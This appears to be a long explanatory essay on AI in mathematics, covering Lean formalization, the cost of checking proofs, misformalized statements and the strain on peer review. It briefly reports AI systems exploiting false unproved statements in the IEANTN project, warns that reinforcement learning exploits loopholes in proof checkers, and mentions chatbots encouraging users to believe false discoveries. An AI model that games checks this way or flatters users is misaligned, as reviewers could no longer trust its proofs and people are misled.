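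Liu helped build OSVerify and picked these examples, so they don't show how often it succeeds where other tools fail. Still, twelve misses in a row suggest that the models tend to overlook the same things, so repeating a similar check adds less than it seems to. If each round had had an independent 50% chance of catching the error, all twelve would have missed it only about once in 4,000 cases.

Long proofs are also harder to check. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring regions must differ. Appel and Haken proved it in 1976 by using a computer to go through a huge number of cases, and a full formalization came only in 2005, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). AI systems can write much longer proofs. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers, has about 17 million lines by Liu's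 account, and a short explanatory note accompanied it in November 2026. Reading one line per second for eight hours a day, a person would need 590 days to finish it. A computer can check such a proof, but an expert would do better to look for a new proof than to check this one by hand.

Proofs also depend on other results. Liu describes Danus, a system in which several AI agents prove small facts and add them to a shared collection. In one project the agents proved 3,157 facts, in chains up to 54 long, and the main theorem depended on 499 of them. If each of those 499 had an independent 99.9 percent chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be about 61 percent. At 99 percent each, it would be below 1 percent. Many errors are easy to repair, so the real odds are better than this. Liu warns that false facts can pile up and ruin a whole run, and wants the computing power for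 checking to grow along with the power for generating. Human mathematics has the same weakness, but its results accumulate slowly enough for people to notice some of the mistakes.

### Are ideas nearly free?

Solutions can be expensive even when attempts are cheap, because most attempts fail. Adamczewski and Bloom gave each AI model $300 per conjecture. GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68 conjectures, about 3 percent, so they put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000. With more attempts and larger budgets it settled five, at a total cost of more than $220,000, or more than $44,000 each.

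In this experiment, checking cost less than generating proofs, because Lean rejected the failed proofs automatically and no expert had to read them. If an expert paid $100 an hour then spent 8 hours on each success, that would add only $800 per success. If each attempt costs g dollars and succeeds with probability p, generation costs an average of g/p per success, however good the filter is. The expert time per success hardly depends on p once the filter is strict enough. On very hard problems, where p is small, a strict filter can therefore make generation the main expense again.

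For easier problems, checking proofs can cost more than generating them. *Lower Bounds for Advection-Diffusion Equations* reports that the AI system QED produced 14 proofs for about $600, or $43 each, and that an expert then confirmed them all. At 8 hours per proof, checking would take 112 hours of expert time, which would cost far more than $600. Comparing costs in dollars also understates the shortage of experts, because a company can rent more computers within a day but cannot train another specialist that quickly.

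Good ideas may also stay rare even as the total number of ideas grows. Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, distinguishes searching for an object of a known kind, such as a counterexample, from inventing a new kind of object. By 1824 Abel had shown that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves every equation of the fifth degree, but this did not explain why some of them can be solved that way and others cannot. Galois found the answer by studying how an equation's solutions can be rearranged, and so created group theory. No list of solved equations would have given him that concept. Gangloff conjectures that current AI systems mostly recombine existing ideas and cannot invent concepts like this. If he is right, p is close to zero for ideas like Galois's, and generating more candidates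 only adds more to check.

Even a good idea may not work until someone has a second one. In 2005, a thousand more strategies for proving Marton's conjecture would have helped only if one of them had been to use random variables and someone had then thought to retry Gowers's old plan.

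## How much of the checking can proof assistants do?

Lean can check every step of a proof once someone has translated it into Lean's language. It does not check whether the translated theorem is the one people meant, or whether the theorem matters. When Tao spoke in March 2026, translation was the main obstacle, because it usually took experts weeks or years. AI systems removed much of that obstacle over the summer. Most of the remaining work is reading that people have to do themselves.

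### From a definition to the kernel

This Lean code proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_sum (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) : Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The code uses Mathlib's definition, in which a number is even if it equals r + r for some r. The top line is the formal statement that if two natural numbers m and n (in Lean these are 0, 1, 2 and so on) are even, then m + n is even. The labels hm and hn refer to the assumptions that m and n are even.

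The other three lines are the proof script. Since m and n are even, some number a satisfies m = a + a and some number b satisfies n = b + b. The last line uses a + b as the number that gives m + n when added to itself. The word "omega" calls a small program, which Lean users call a tactic, to do the remaining arithmetic. The script is therefore closer to a set of instructions for building a proof than to the proof itself.

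Lean follows the instructions and builds a proof object, a single expression that contains every step, including those omega filled in. Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 3 has the type "natural number", and a proof that m + n is even has the type "m + n is even". Lean's kernel, a small program, works out the type of the proof object from its parts and accepts the theorem if that type matches the statement.

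The kernel only checks the proof object, regardless of where it came from. It would reject a faulty one even if the omega tactic had a bug or an AI system had found the script by trial and error. *From Solvers to Research* explains that this is why nobody needs to trust the tactics. Programmers have also written separate kernels that recheck the same objects, in case the main one has a bug.

Finally, a Lean command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used by the earlier theorems it relies on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another lets a proof group related objects and treat each group as one object. The third, a form of the axiom of choice, lets a proof pick a member from a collection without giving a rule for picking it. The list also shows if a "sorry" remains in the theorem's proof or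 in any proof it relies on.

When a proof assistant accepts a proof, it has checked that the statement, exactly as written, follows from the listed axioms and the definitions it uses. Readers must still trust that the axioms don't contradict each other, that the kernel and the computer work, and that nobody has tampered with the process. In a February post about First Proof, Tao warned that a "Lean certificate" can be worthless if the proof adds its own axioms or contains malicious code. These problems have standard remedies, such as reading the list of axioms and rechecking the proof on a clean machine.

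Some theorems also depend on results that nobody has formalized yet. *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network* (Tao, 2026) describes a theorem about the least common multiple of the numbers from 1 to n. Lean has verified all of the proof except an estimate from a 2018 paper by Dusart, which the proof assumes. Readers told that Lean has checked a theorem therefore also need to know what its proof assumed.

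### Statements that miss the point

Suppose someone writes "(n − 1) + 1 = n for every natural number n" in Lean to record the obvious fact that taking 1 away from a number and adding it back changes nothing. Lean's natural numbers don't include negative numbers, so subtraction gives 0 whenever the usual answer would be negative. At n = 0, the left side is (0 − 1) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1, while the right side is 0. The formal statement is false, so the kernel will reject every attempt to prove it. The writer can fix it by switching to integers or requiring n to be at least 1.

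The author will notice this mistake because the proof will fail. The same rule can also make a wrong statement provable, which is worse. Lean accepts "n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n", although the usual answer is −1. Jason Rute (2025) gave a similar example on the Lean community's chat server. If someone types "1/2 < 1" without specifying the kind of number, Lean treats 1 and 2 as natural numbers, rounds 1/2 down to 0, and proves that 0 is less than 1. The author may discover the mistake only when a later step depends on 1/2 being a half.

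A statement can also be empty, meaning that nothing meets its conditions. Lean accepts both "every natural number below 0 is prime" and "no natural number below 0 is prime", because there is no natural number below 0 to serve as a counterexample to either. The problem is obvious here, but a research theorem may have a dozen conditions, and if two of them contradict each other, the theorem is just as empty. One way to guard against this is to find at least one object that meets all the conditions.

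False statements do more damage when other proofs can use them. A shared project might contain "(n − 1) + 1 = n for every n" with a sorry where its proof should be. Setting n = 0 gives 1 = 0. The rules of logic allow a proof of any statement from this contradiction, so every later theorem in the project becomes easy to prove.

Tao saw this happen in the Integrated Explicit Analytic Number Theory Network (IEANTN), which he started in 2025 to formalize many related papers about prime numbers in one place. The project included results from the literature as statements without proofs, and people had formalized some of them incorrectly. AI systems often exploited the false ones. Human reviewers usually noticed immediately because the proofs were suspiciously easy, but in a few cases they noticed only when difficult later results also turned out to be mysteriously easy. AI systems also helped find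 such mistakes when a false statement had a simple counterexample, but Tao said that searches of the whole project were far from comprehensive.

### Who reads the statement

Someone who understands both the subject and Lean has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. Tao said in February that the risk of a subtle error is especially high when AI has written the statement as well as the proof. Other AI programs can score how closely a formal statement matches its source. *From Solvers to Research* notes that such a score may reduce reviewers' work but does not establish that the two mean the same thing.

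The comparison can be very quick. In July 2026 a colleague sent Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, a 12-page AI-generated counterexample to a question of Alexander Grothendieck's. Buzzard recounts in Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that he refused to read it and asked for a Lean version, which arrived four hours later. He first scanned the 1,076 lines to check that they would not delete his files, which Lean code can do. He then needed less than five minutes to confirm that the statement used only concepts from Mathlib, that it said what his colleague claimed, and that Lean accepted the proof.

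Buzzard could be so quick because he already trusted Mathlib's definitions. Many people have used them and proved theorems about them, so a mistake in one would probably have led to strange results by now. If a file introduces its own definitions, the reader must check each one that the statement uses, along with any that those depend on. Definitions that appear only inside the proof don't need checking, because they can't change what the theorem means.

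Fermat's last theorem shows how much reading this can save. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Its statement in Lean uses only natural numbers, addition and powers, so a student could check it. In September 2026 an Anthropic model finished a formal proof millions of lines long, and nobody has to read those lines to know that the theorem is true.

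A number theorist who wants to reuse an intermediate result from the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem can't assume that it matches the version in the original paper. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used one AI agent to compare parts of the code with the papers behind them and another to challenge the first agent's findings. Asher found no mathematical error, but some intermediate results covered only the special curves the proof needs, and others used different definitions from the papers.

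### Speed, length and cost

In June 2026 an OpenAI model wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks to formalize one counterexample and the number theory behind it. Mathlib had taken nine years to reach 2.3 million lines, so the model wrote lines about 80 times as fast as Mathlib's contributors together had on average. The work included global class field theory, which takes more than 100 pages to prove on paper. A year earlier, formalizing it had seemed like a fantasy to Buzzard.

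An AI model took 11 days to produce a formal proof of Fermat's last theorem. Spektrum's *Lean-Beweisprüfer* reports that Buzzard had planned five years and £1 million for his own version. However, he explained in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he was formalizing a modern proof, while the AI model followed a 1995 account of Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor's original argument. *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Bailey, 2026) reports that experts had needed months to check that argument in the 1990s.

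The AI-written proof is also far longer than Wiles's. His paper has 129 pages and the Lean code has 13 million lines (Udinmwen, 2026, *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*). The ratio of a formal proof's length to the human proof's length is called its de Bruijn factor, a term that Computational Complexity took from the recent book on Lean. At 40 lines to a page, the factor here would be about 2,500. This exaggerates the difference, because the code also has to prove a great deal that Wiles could cite from earlier papers. But the code is more than five times as long as all of Mathlib was in July, which suggests that much of it is repetition.

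Even a careful formalization has to fill in a lot. In *Autoformalization and the future of math and science*, Patrick Shafto, who runs a mathematics programme at the US defence research agency DARPA, counts 39 formal definitions and lemmas behind a single theorem, taken from a paper with only 19 definitions and lemmas in total.

The computing time needed depends heavily on the tool. In his Stanford talk, *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, Tao described the Equational Theories Project, which covered 22 million questions about which laws of algebra imply which others. Older automated provers, without modern AI, could settle about 95 percent of them. The leading AI models of spring 2026 could solve 99.9 percent and supply Lean proofs, but they needed about 30 minutes for each question. At that rate, a single model would need 11 million hours, or more than 1,200 years, to work through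 all 22 million. Tao therefore recommends starting with the tools that need the least computing time and saving frontier AI and human experts for the questions that remain.

Formalization also takes more work in areas that Mathlib covers poorly. According to *Accelerating mathematics*, an early 2026 post on Buzzard's Xena blog, Mathlib still lacked hundreds of definitions used in modern mathematics. Computational Complexity suggests that de Bruijn factors are probably very large in the theory of computation, which would explain why people have formalized few of its theorems. Even in Tao's own area, contributors were still working in May on Mertens' theorems, which are basic nineteenth-century results about primes.

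AI can now write the missing theory, as it did with class field theory, but this doesn't automatically fill the gap in Mathlib. Tao said in his Stanford talk that developers train autoformalizers mostly to produce code that compiles. The systems may prove the same fact repeatedly where a person would prove one general lemma, and their code is hard to combine with an existing project.

*When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* summarizes an expert's review of one such proof, which an AI agent had written for a theorem in algebraic geometry. At one point the natural step was to show that two quantities, A and B, are equal. The agent proved only that B is zero whenever A is zero, which was enough for this theorem but is of little use for anything else. The agent also gave new names to things Mathlib already contained.

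### The June tipping point

On June 21, 2026, Tao posted on Mathstodon that for several weeks AI had finished almost every formalization task he issued in the IEANTN project within hours, according to the same article. Before then, volunteers who knew both number theory and Lean had needed weeks to claim and complete such tasks. The AI proofs were hundreds of lines longer than human ones, contained redundant code, and often used the wrong level of generality. Reading and organizing them had become the bottleneck.

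The post was about one project, whose tasks suit AI unusually well, but Chinese technology media reported the next day that AI had broken through a critical threshold and overwhelmed mathematicians. IPAM's *Integrated Explicit Analytic Number Theory network* describes the project's work as formalizing estimates with exact constants, which involves long, routine calculations that teach mathematicians little. The calculations are also fragile, because one arithmetic slip can make every later bound unreliable. Checking them by machine is therefore very useful, and mathematicians lose little by not doing it by hand. Math Inc., which makes the autoformalizer Gauss, sponsors the project.

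In January, Tao (2026) thanked volunteers for "an immense amount of progress in just over 24 hours" (*Explicit estimates, outstanding tasks v2*), so the comparison of weeks with hours can't apply to every task. The weeks also include the time that tasks spent waiting for someone to claim them, while an AI system can start at once.

Still, later events support the larger claim. Less than three months after Tao's post, AI formalized the proof of Fermat's last theorem, which is far from routine. Together, the two cases suggest that by the autumn AI could formalize most proofs that someone had already written out in detail. For such proofs, checking that each step is correct is no longer much of a bottleneck.

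By May, IEANTN had found a few errors in published papers, most of them minor. Many numerical tables were wrong in the last digit because of rounding by the computers that produced them. A referee would be unlikely to recompute such a table, and most readers would never notice the error. The project now makes each bound slightly weaker than the published one, typically by a factor such as 1.01 or 1.02, so that a rounding error doesn't invalidate everything that depends on the bound.

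### What Tao wants formalization for

Tao has long valued Lean for reducing the need for trust between collaborators, as well as for catching errors. In his Stanford talk, he said that mathematical collaboration traditionally requires a great deal of trust, because one wrong step can invalidate a proof. An unreliable co-author can ruin it if nobody rechecks that person's part. When Lean checks each step, it no longer matters whether the author is a famous professor, a student or an AI model.

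Reputation has misled mathematicians before. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a high school teacher, solved a famous problem of Gauss's about certain number systems. Venkatesh's *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines* recounts that mathematicians disregarded the proof until after Heegner's death, and recognized it as essentially valid only after others had proved the result in different ways. Venkatesh attributes the neglect partly to imprecise passages in an older book that Heegner used, and partly to his being an outsider who wrote in an unfashionable style. A Lean proof would have settled whether Heegner was right.

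Shinichi Mochizuki has the opposite problem. He is an established mathematician, but few experts accept his proof of the abc conjecture, which relates addition to prime factors. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix pointed to a gap years ago, and his supporters have not managed to explain that step to anyone else. A team is now trying to formalize the proof, and *Some Notes on AI* suggests that the attempt could show conclusively that the gap exists. A finished Lean proof would end the dispute, but if the team gets stuck without showing that the disputed step is false, Mochizuki's supporters can say that the team misunderstood him.

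Formalization also lets readers study one lemma alone. In a written paper, the author may not make clear which steps are new and which are standard. Tao told Patel that in a Lean proof he can take any lemma, see exactly what it assumes and concludes, and judge whether he has seen something like it before. If he hasn't, and he can see how it would help prove the main result, the lemma probably contains the new idea.

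The same precision lets strangers divide up the work. In an earlier post about Lean projects with a blueprint, Tao called the amount of "decoupling" remarkable. One person can prove a lemma without understanding the whole argument. Another can plan the argument without knowing Lean, and a Lean expert can improve the code without knowing the field. In the Equational Theories Project, one participant might find a proof on paper, another would translate it into Lean, and a third would turn it into a program and run it on millions of similar questions. The participants settled all 22 million questions in three months. Nobody had to check the others' work by hand, which used to be close to a full-time job for the organizer of a large online collaboration.

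Lean gives AI developers a strict training signal without human grading. The model proposes a proof, Lean accepts or rejects it, and training makes the kind of attempt that passed more likely. Lean can also help catch false claims. Buzzard once gave a formalization team an AI-written summary of some theory he needed, after reading it himself. Their tool proved that one of the summary's claims was false by constructing a counterexample. A human referee might only have reported that a step was hard to follow, leaving it unclear whether the author or the referee was at fault.

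Training makes loopholes in a proof checker more dangerous. Tao told Patel that a proof assistant must offer no way to get a certified proof without actually proving the statement, because reinforcement learning is "just so good at finding these backdoors". The model makes a huge number of attempts, and developers reward those that pass. If a flaw lets a bad proof pass, the model gets the same reward as for a good one and learns to use the flaw. A human author might work with the same software for years without coming across the flaw. In IEANTN, the kernel worked correctly, but there was a loophole in the statements that people had given it. The same strictness must therefore apply to everything the AI system can use in a proof.

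### Cleaning up afterwards

In March, Tao was fairly relaxed about long, unreadable machine proofs. He imagined whole professions of mathematicians who would take a giant Lean proof, remove parts, and look for more elegant versions, perhaps using AI to rewrite the proof and grade the results. This is safer than editing prose because Lean can recheck the proof after every change. On the Erdős problem website, people had already taken machine proofs of about 3,000 lines, asked other AI systems to summarize them, and then written their own.

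By May, Tao had found a reason this might not happen. In his Stanford talk, he separated formalization that aims only to show a theorem is true from formalization that also aims at elegant, readable and reusable code. He said AI was good enough for the first kind, but for the second, people still had to plan the work and give AI only small, well-defined tasks. He asked the audience to imagine a million lines of tangled code that verified the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills a great many papers. Mathematicians would be glad to have the code, but far fewer people would then volunteer to write a good version, because the rewards in mathematics go to whoever does something first.

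The team behind the sphere-packing project had the same worry when Math Inc. completed the project's formal proof without telling them. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Avigad quotes a colleague who calls this "drive-by proving". The team's members, mostly early in their careers, feared that the company would announce that the project was finished, which would leave them with no reason to clean up the code. The company's promise to help eased the worry, but other teams can't count on such a promise, and an AI developer gains much more publicity from the first proof than from a cleaned-up version.

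### A language for hunches

Besides proofs, mathematicians tell each other that a conjecture is probably true, that a strategy looks promising, or that a method will never work. The semi-formal language that Tao wished for would express these judgements, which Lean cannot. He pointed out to Patel that mathematicians have written proofs since Euclid, but agreed on a complete list of axioms and rules only in the early twentieth century. Those rules let programmers build proof assistants and train AI on them. Nobody has comparable rules for judging plausibility.

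Gauss's guess about prime numbers shows what such rules would have to cover. He estimated that there are about x/ln x primes up to x, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a million, this gives 72,382, about 8 percent below the true count of 78,498. For a billion, the estimate is about 5 percent too low. This improvement is encouraging, but it doesn't prove anything about larger numbers.

Probability theory can measure how much a passed test should encourage a mathematician. Suppose a mathematician thinks a conjecture has a 50 percent chance of being true, and it then passes a test. The chance rises to 91 percent if a false conjecture would pass the test only 10 percent of the time, but only to 53 percent if a false one would pass 90 percent of the time. The result depends on an estimate of how often false conjectures pass, and mathematicians can reasonably disagree about that. A refined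 version of Gauss's formula for counting primes shows how badly they could go wrong. It gives slightly too many primes for every large number anyone has tested, yet John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it sometimes gives too few. The first time this happens is probably near 10³¹⁶, which no computer could reach by counting.

Mathematicians nevertheless have strong, well-founded beliefs about primes. Tao explained that they treat primes as if someone had chosen them by rolling dice, with a few obvious patterns added. This model predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that are two apart, such as 11 and 13, and he said experts were completely convinced of this prediction without a proof. The model also predicts that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and Tao said a counterexample would be a serious blow to the model.

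Tao doesn't know how to turn this kind of reasoning into a language that AI could use. There is only one history of mathematics to learn from, with perhaps a hundred turning points. He suggested letting small AI systems develop their own strategies for very simple problems, so that researchers could compare many artificial histories. Venkatesh has a more basic doubt. He argues that a formal language that truly followed human thinking would amount to a model of part of the human brain. If he is right, Tao is asking for something much harder to build than another proof assistant.

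### What a formal proof leaves out

Venkatesh also thinks that formal proofs leave out much of what makes mathematics meaningful to people. He takes an example from Edward Huntington, an American mathematician who studied systems of axioms in the early twentieth century. Huntington noticed that axioms determine the answer to a question but don't explain why anyone asked it, or why someone named one combination of symbols and not another. People make these choices according to what interests them and what they find easy to think about.

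A machine proof can be correct but very hard for people to follow. Textbooks usually define a group, one of the basic structures of algebra, with three or four simple axioms. The program OTTER proved that a single complicated equation is enough. Its proof takes about thirty lines, but Venkatesh challenges readers to work out how even the first line leads to the second. Breaking the proof into smaller steps would make each one easier to follow but the proof far too long. He says he could never use this definition in a course, although it is logically as good as the usual one.

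Venkatesh also compares his own solution to a competition problem with that of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes Lean proofs. The problem asks for which positive whole numbers a and b the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stays the same for all large n. (The only answer is a = b = 1.) Venkatesh looked at remainders after division by one prime at a time, because school algebra mostly still works there. AlphaProof worked directly with remainders after division by ab + 1, which in effect handles several primes at once. Both arguments are valid, so checking them in Lean gives no basis for choosing between them. Venkatesh's method suits a person with a limited memory who wants to reuse familiar techniques, and mathematicians adopt one concept over another for reasons like this.

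Tao answers that people can still take a formal proof apart and rewrite it in their own terms. This works if somebody wants to do it and the proof contains an idea they can recover. He admitted to Patel that some theorems may have no such proof. For example, nobody has found an elegant proof of the four-colour theorem after fifty years. Venkatesh does not reject formal language. He and his co-authors worked out a large part of one theory from examples before they had axioms for its main concept, but they needed the axioms to explain it to outsiders.

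Avigad's view has become more hopeful. In *The Future of Mathematics*, an October guest post on Tao's blog, Avigad (2026) accepts that solving problems no longer leads automatically to understanding when AI does the work. He advises mathematicians to attempt harder problems and to remember that they choose which questions to ask. He gives the example of Bernhard Riemann, whose advisor Gauss reportedly made him lecture on the topic he had prepared least. The lecture introduced a new way of describing curved spaces, and Einstein built general relativity on it decades later. Avigad credits his colleague Matthew Ballard with observing that no reinforcement-learning system could have graded Riemann's choices, because the benefits were too spread out and took too long to appear.

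## Are human referees being overwhelmed, and what does Tao want them to do?

Tao gave no figures when he told Patel in March that human reviewers were already overwhelmed. Figures for science as a whole support his claim. There is less evidence for mathematics, and much of it is what editors say about their own journals.

Tao sounded more cautious five months later. In his essay *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026), which grew out of a public lecture in July, he wrote that AI-generated proofs "will overwhelm" a review system that depends on volunteers. He assumes that AI will soon handle a reasonable share of research tasks, and his warning applies if mathematicians leave their policies and culture as they are. In March he had been talking about all of science, which may explain why he described the flood as already here.

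### Counting submissions

According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026), the many scientific journals that use the submission platform ScholarOne Manuscripts received 33 percent more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after growth of 17 percent the year before. Together, these increases come to about 56 percent in two years, and journals probably did not find 56 percent more referees in that time.

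Submissions to arXiv have also risen, reaching a record 26,000 in September 2025, according to the research institute Data & Society. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* reports that they passed 30,000 for the first time in March 2026, more than double the 2020 level. But arXiv also covers physics and computing, and Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) describes computer science as the field most exposed to AI.

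Mathematicians posted 39,999 new articles on arXiv in 2023, according to *Article statistics for 2023*. If each went to one journal, and one referee spent eight to ten hours on it, refereeing them all would take 320,000 to 400,000 hours. That is a year's full-time work for roughly 200 people, and nearly all of it is unpaid. If the number of papers grew by a third, as it did at ScholarOne's journals, refereeing would take the equivalent of about 65 more full-time people. The true load could be higher or lower, because some preprints never go to a journal and others go to several before one accepts them.

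Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* reports a sharp recent increase in mathematics submissions to arXiv. Such increases are easy to misjudge, as happened in theoretical physics. *Looks Like it is Happening…* (2026), a post on Peter Woit's blog, counted papers in one of arXiv's physics sections and seemed to show the January total rising from 659 in 2025 to 1,137 in 2026. Readers worked out that the increase was in revisions of papers, and Fowlie (2026) doubted that even this was real. If a search dates each paper by its latest version, every revision moves a paper from an earlier month to a recent one, so recent months look fuller even when authors are writing no more than before.

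Waiting times also indicate whether referees are falling behind. The London Mathematical Society reports that papers at one of its general journals waited less time for acceptance in 2025 than in 2023, so referees there were apparently coping. But the figures cover only accepted papers, and editors can shorten those waits by rejecting more papers without review, which leaves more referees for the rest. The figures also predate the growth of 2026.

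### More papers or worse papers

Much of the increase in submissions to the *Open Journal of Astrophysics* consists of articles that look plausible but are scientifically flawed, according to *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (telescoper, 2026). Telescoper, an astronomer who edits the journal, has no complaint about competent scientists who use AI to work faster.

Data & Society reports a similar pattern at arXiv, where regular contributors have mostly not changed their habits and the surge comes mainly from new submitters. Some of them sincerely believe they have discovered something, after long encouragement from a chatbot. Others are padding their CVs with survey articles with no real content. ArXiv's rejection rate used to be low and stable but has climbed sharply since 2023. The number of papers arXiv holds back for a closer look has climbed even faster, according to CERN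 Courier, and this puts a major strain on its staff and volunteer moderators.

For mathematics, the evidence on quality is mostly testimony. Monash Lens describes editorial boards as "inundated with AI-written papers". The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which more than 4,400 people have signed, warns that plausible but unreliable arguments are putting increasing pressure on peer review.

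Ilka Agricola, who chairs the International Mathematical Union's Committee on Publishing, went further in the press release. She thought honest and competent use of AI as a research assistant was only a small part of what was going on, and "the by far larger part is a total mess". In the same release, printed in Silicon Reckoner's *The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at Oxford, fears that wrong results will clutter the literature and that others will build on them.

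Agricola is a good witness because her committee deals with publishing across all of mathematics. But a committee like hers tends to hear more about papers that cause trouble than about those that don't. Her statement makes it very likely that mathematics journals had a real problem by June, but it doesn't show how large the problem was.

### How many papers disclose AI

The share of mathematics preprints that acknowledge AI is much better documented. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, found that it rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August. In August, 6 percent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

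A hand count in September came out higher. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026), Hendrik De Bie of Ghent University opened every new paper that appeared in two of arXiv's mathematics sections from Monday to Friday of one week. Of the 152 papers, 53 reported using AI for the mathematics and another 8 only for things like language or figures, about 40 percent in total. Six reported using no AI, and 85 had no statement about AI use. De Bie wrote personally to all of the roughly 300 authors, asking them to add a statement or improve the one they had. When he published his results, he had received 33 replies, some of them written by AI.

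These figures probably overstate how fast AI use grew, because mathematicians also became more willing to mention it. The Leiden Declaration asked them to do so in June, between Abrishami's two dates. The figures probably also understate how common AI had become, because many authors don't mention using it. In astronomy, one study estimated from unusual word frequencies that more than half of recent papers had help from a language model, and only a tiny fraction of them disclosed it. That estimate depends on a guess about how often astronomers would have used those words without AI.

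None of this measures how many papers are bad. An author who asks AI to look for mistakes before submitting may even save the referee some work. But the disclosures show that AI was part of ordinary mathematical research by the autumn, so editors could no longer deal with the problem by rejecting every paper that used it.

### A shortage older than AI

Even before AI, editors often struggled to find a single referee for an excellent paper, according to Weinreich (2026) in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, an essay that calls for total opposition to AI in mathematics. Weinreich adds that many good papers have never been cited, so mathematicians were already producing more than they could absorb. Tao agrees that the strain is older than AI, and points to the growing volume of papers and to major proofs that have become longer and more specialized.

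ArXiv's mathematics section has also grown. It received 94 articles in January 1996, according to *Article statistics for 1996*, and 2,965 in January 2023. Much of the increase came from mathematicians who had always written papers and had begun to post them online, so the figures overstate the growth in mathematics itself.

The earlier shortage makes it harder to say how much of the present trouble AI has caused. It also means that even a modest rise in submissions could start a backlog.

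### New rules for authors

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who submit AI output without checking it. The rule applies only where a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what the AI wrote, according to the wording quoted by The Aperiodical, a mathematics website. Such evidence might be a reference to a paper that doesn't exist, or a chatbot's leftover offer to make further changes. The rule is therefore narrower than the ban on "AI slop" that 404 Media reported. Penalized authors may not post on arXiv for a year, and after that a reputable journal or conference must accept their papers before they can post them there.

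The rule catches careless authors but misses most wrong proofs, because a proof can have a subtle gap on page 30 without fake references, stray chatbot remarks or other incontrovertible evidence of carelessness.

The penalty also passes some of the work on to referees. Sigurðsson of arXiv told CERN Courier that suspended authors often need peer-reviewed papers before they can post freely again, and that three are typically enough. If those are mathematics papers, reinstating each author takes 24 to 30 hours of referees' time, even if the first journal accepts every paper. ArXiv has shifted work this way before. The Decoder reported that its computer science section now takes review articles and position papers only after they pass peer review.

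Journals have concentrated on disclosure. Springer told an editorial board De Bie serves on that, by the end of 2026, it would require an AI statement with every new submission. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) says all mathematics journals and conferences should urgently require detailed statements, and he includes one of his own. He used an AI model to find examples and legal precedents, to find words he could describe but not recall, and to help with the bibliography, but wrote all the text himself.

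The Leiden Declaration asks authors to include a section on the tools and computing resources they used. Under the heading "Support the needs of reviewing", it also asks them to give precise and complete references to earlier results, and to provide formal proofs where feasible and appropriate. Authors remain responsible for everything in the paper. The declaration calls on professional societies to lead the writing of rules for reviewing, which might require a human-written description of the central argument or a review by outsiders before submission. Outside review would help journals more than referees, because the outsiders would have to be the same experts who already referee papers.

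Good disclosure of AI use can make refereeing easier. Referees usually trust an author with a good record, but that record is little evidence that a lemma proved by an AI system is correct. De Bie recommends that authors name the model, say which theorem or lemma it worked on, and explain whether it was used to explore ideas, write the proof or review it. A referee who knows this can read those parts more closely.

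But a disclosure does not reduce the number of papers, and it depends on the author's honesty. Some authors De Bie contacted refused to name the AI model they used. Tao thinks mathematicians absolutely must avoid a situation where colleagues hide their AI use for fear of criticism. Any penalty for using AI makes such secrecy more likely, so a journal that wants honest disclosures can't treat them as grounds for suspicion.

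### Proofs without a sponsor

The Erdős problems website relies on volunteers to check proofs, whereas a journal editor picks a referee and asks for a report. By August the site had dozens of AI-generated proofs, and Tao thought many were probably correct. But for a substantial number, no expert had volunteered to check the proof and vouch for it. In several cases, the submitters said they were not qualified to judge the proof themselves.

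Experts have understandable reasons to hold back. Many of these problems are obscure, so confirming a solution brings little credit, and anyone who vouches for a wrong proof looks foolish. Even with a Lean proof, someone would have to check that it answers Erdős's question and that nobody had answered it before, which was the slowest part of the work on Aletheia's answers.

Referees also lose the ability to question the author, one of the most useful parts of refereeing, when submitters don't understand their own proof. Nick Katz exposed the flaw in Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem by sending him questions. A submitter who can't answer can only pass the question to an AI model and send back its reply, which the referee also has to check.

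On the website, AI produced proofs faster than qualified people were willing to check them. This gives Tao's March claim some of the support that journal figures don't yet provide. But the website is a small case, and its problems are unusually easy to attack with AI. It also doesn't show that mathematicians were too busy, since some experts may not have cared about these problems.

### What Tao wants referees for

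Tao argues for keeping human referees because a result needs acceptance as well as checking for errors. Lean or a good AI model might eventually do the checking. Acceptance requires other mathematicians to regard the result as worth knowing and begin to use it in their own work. Authors can encourage this by writing well, but neither they nor their tools can do it on the community's behalf. In Tao's account, editors and referees provide this acceptance, voluntarily and largely without credit.

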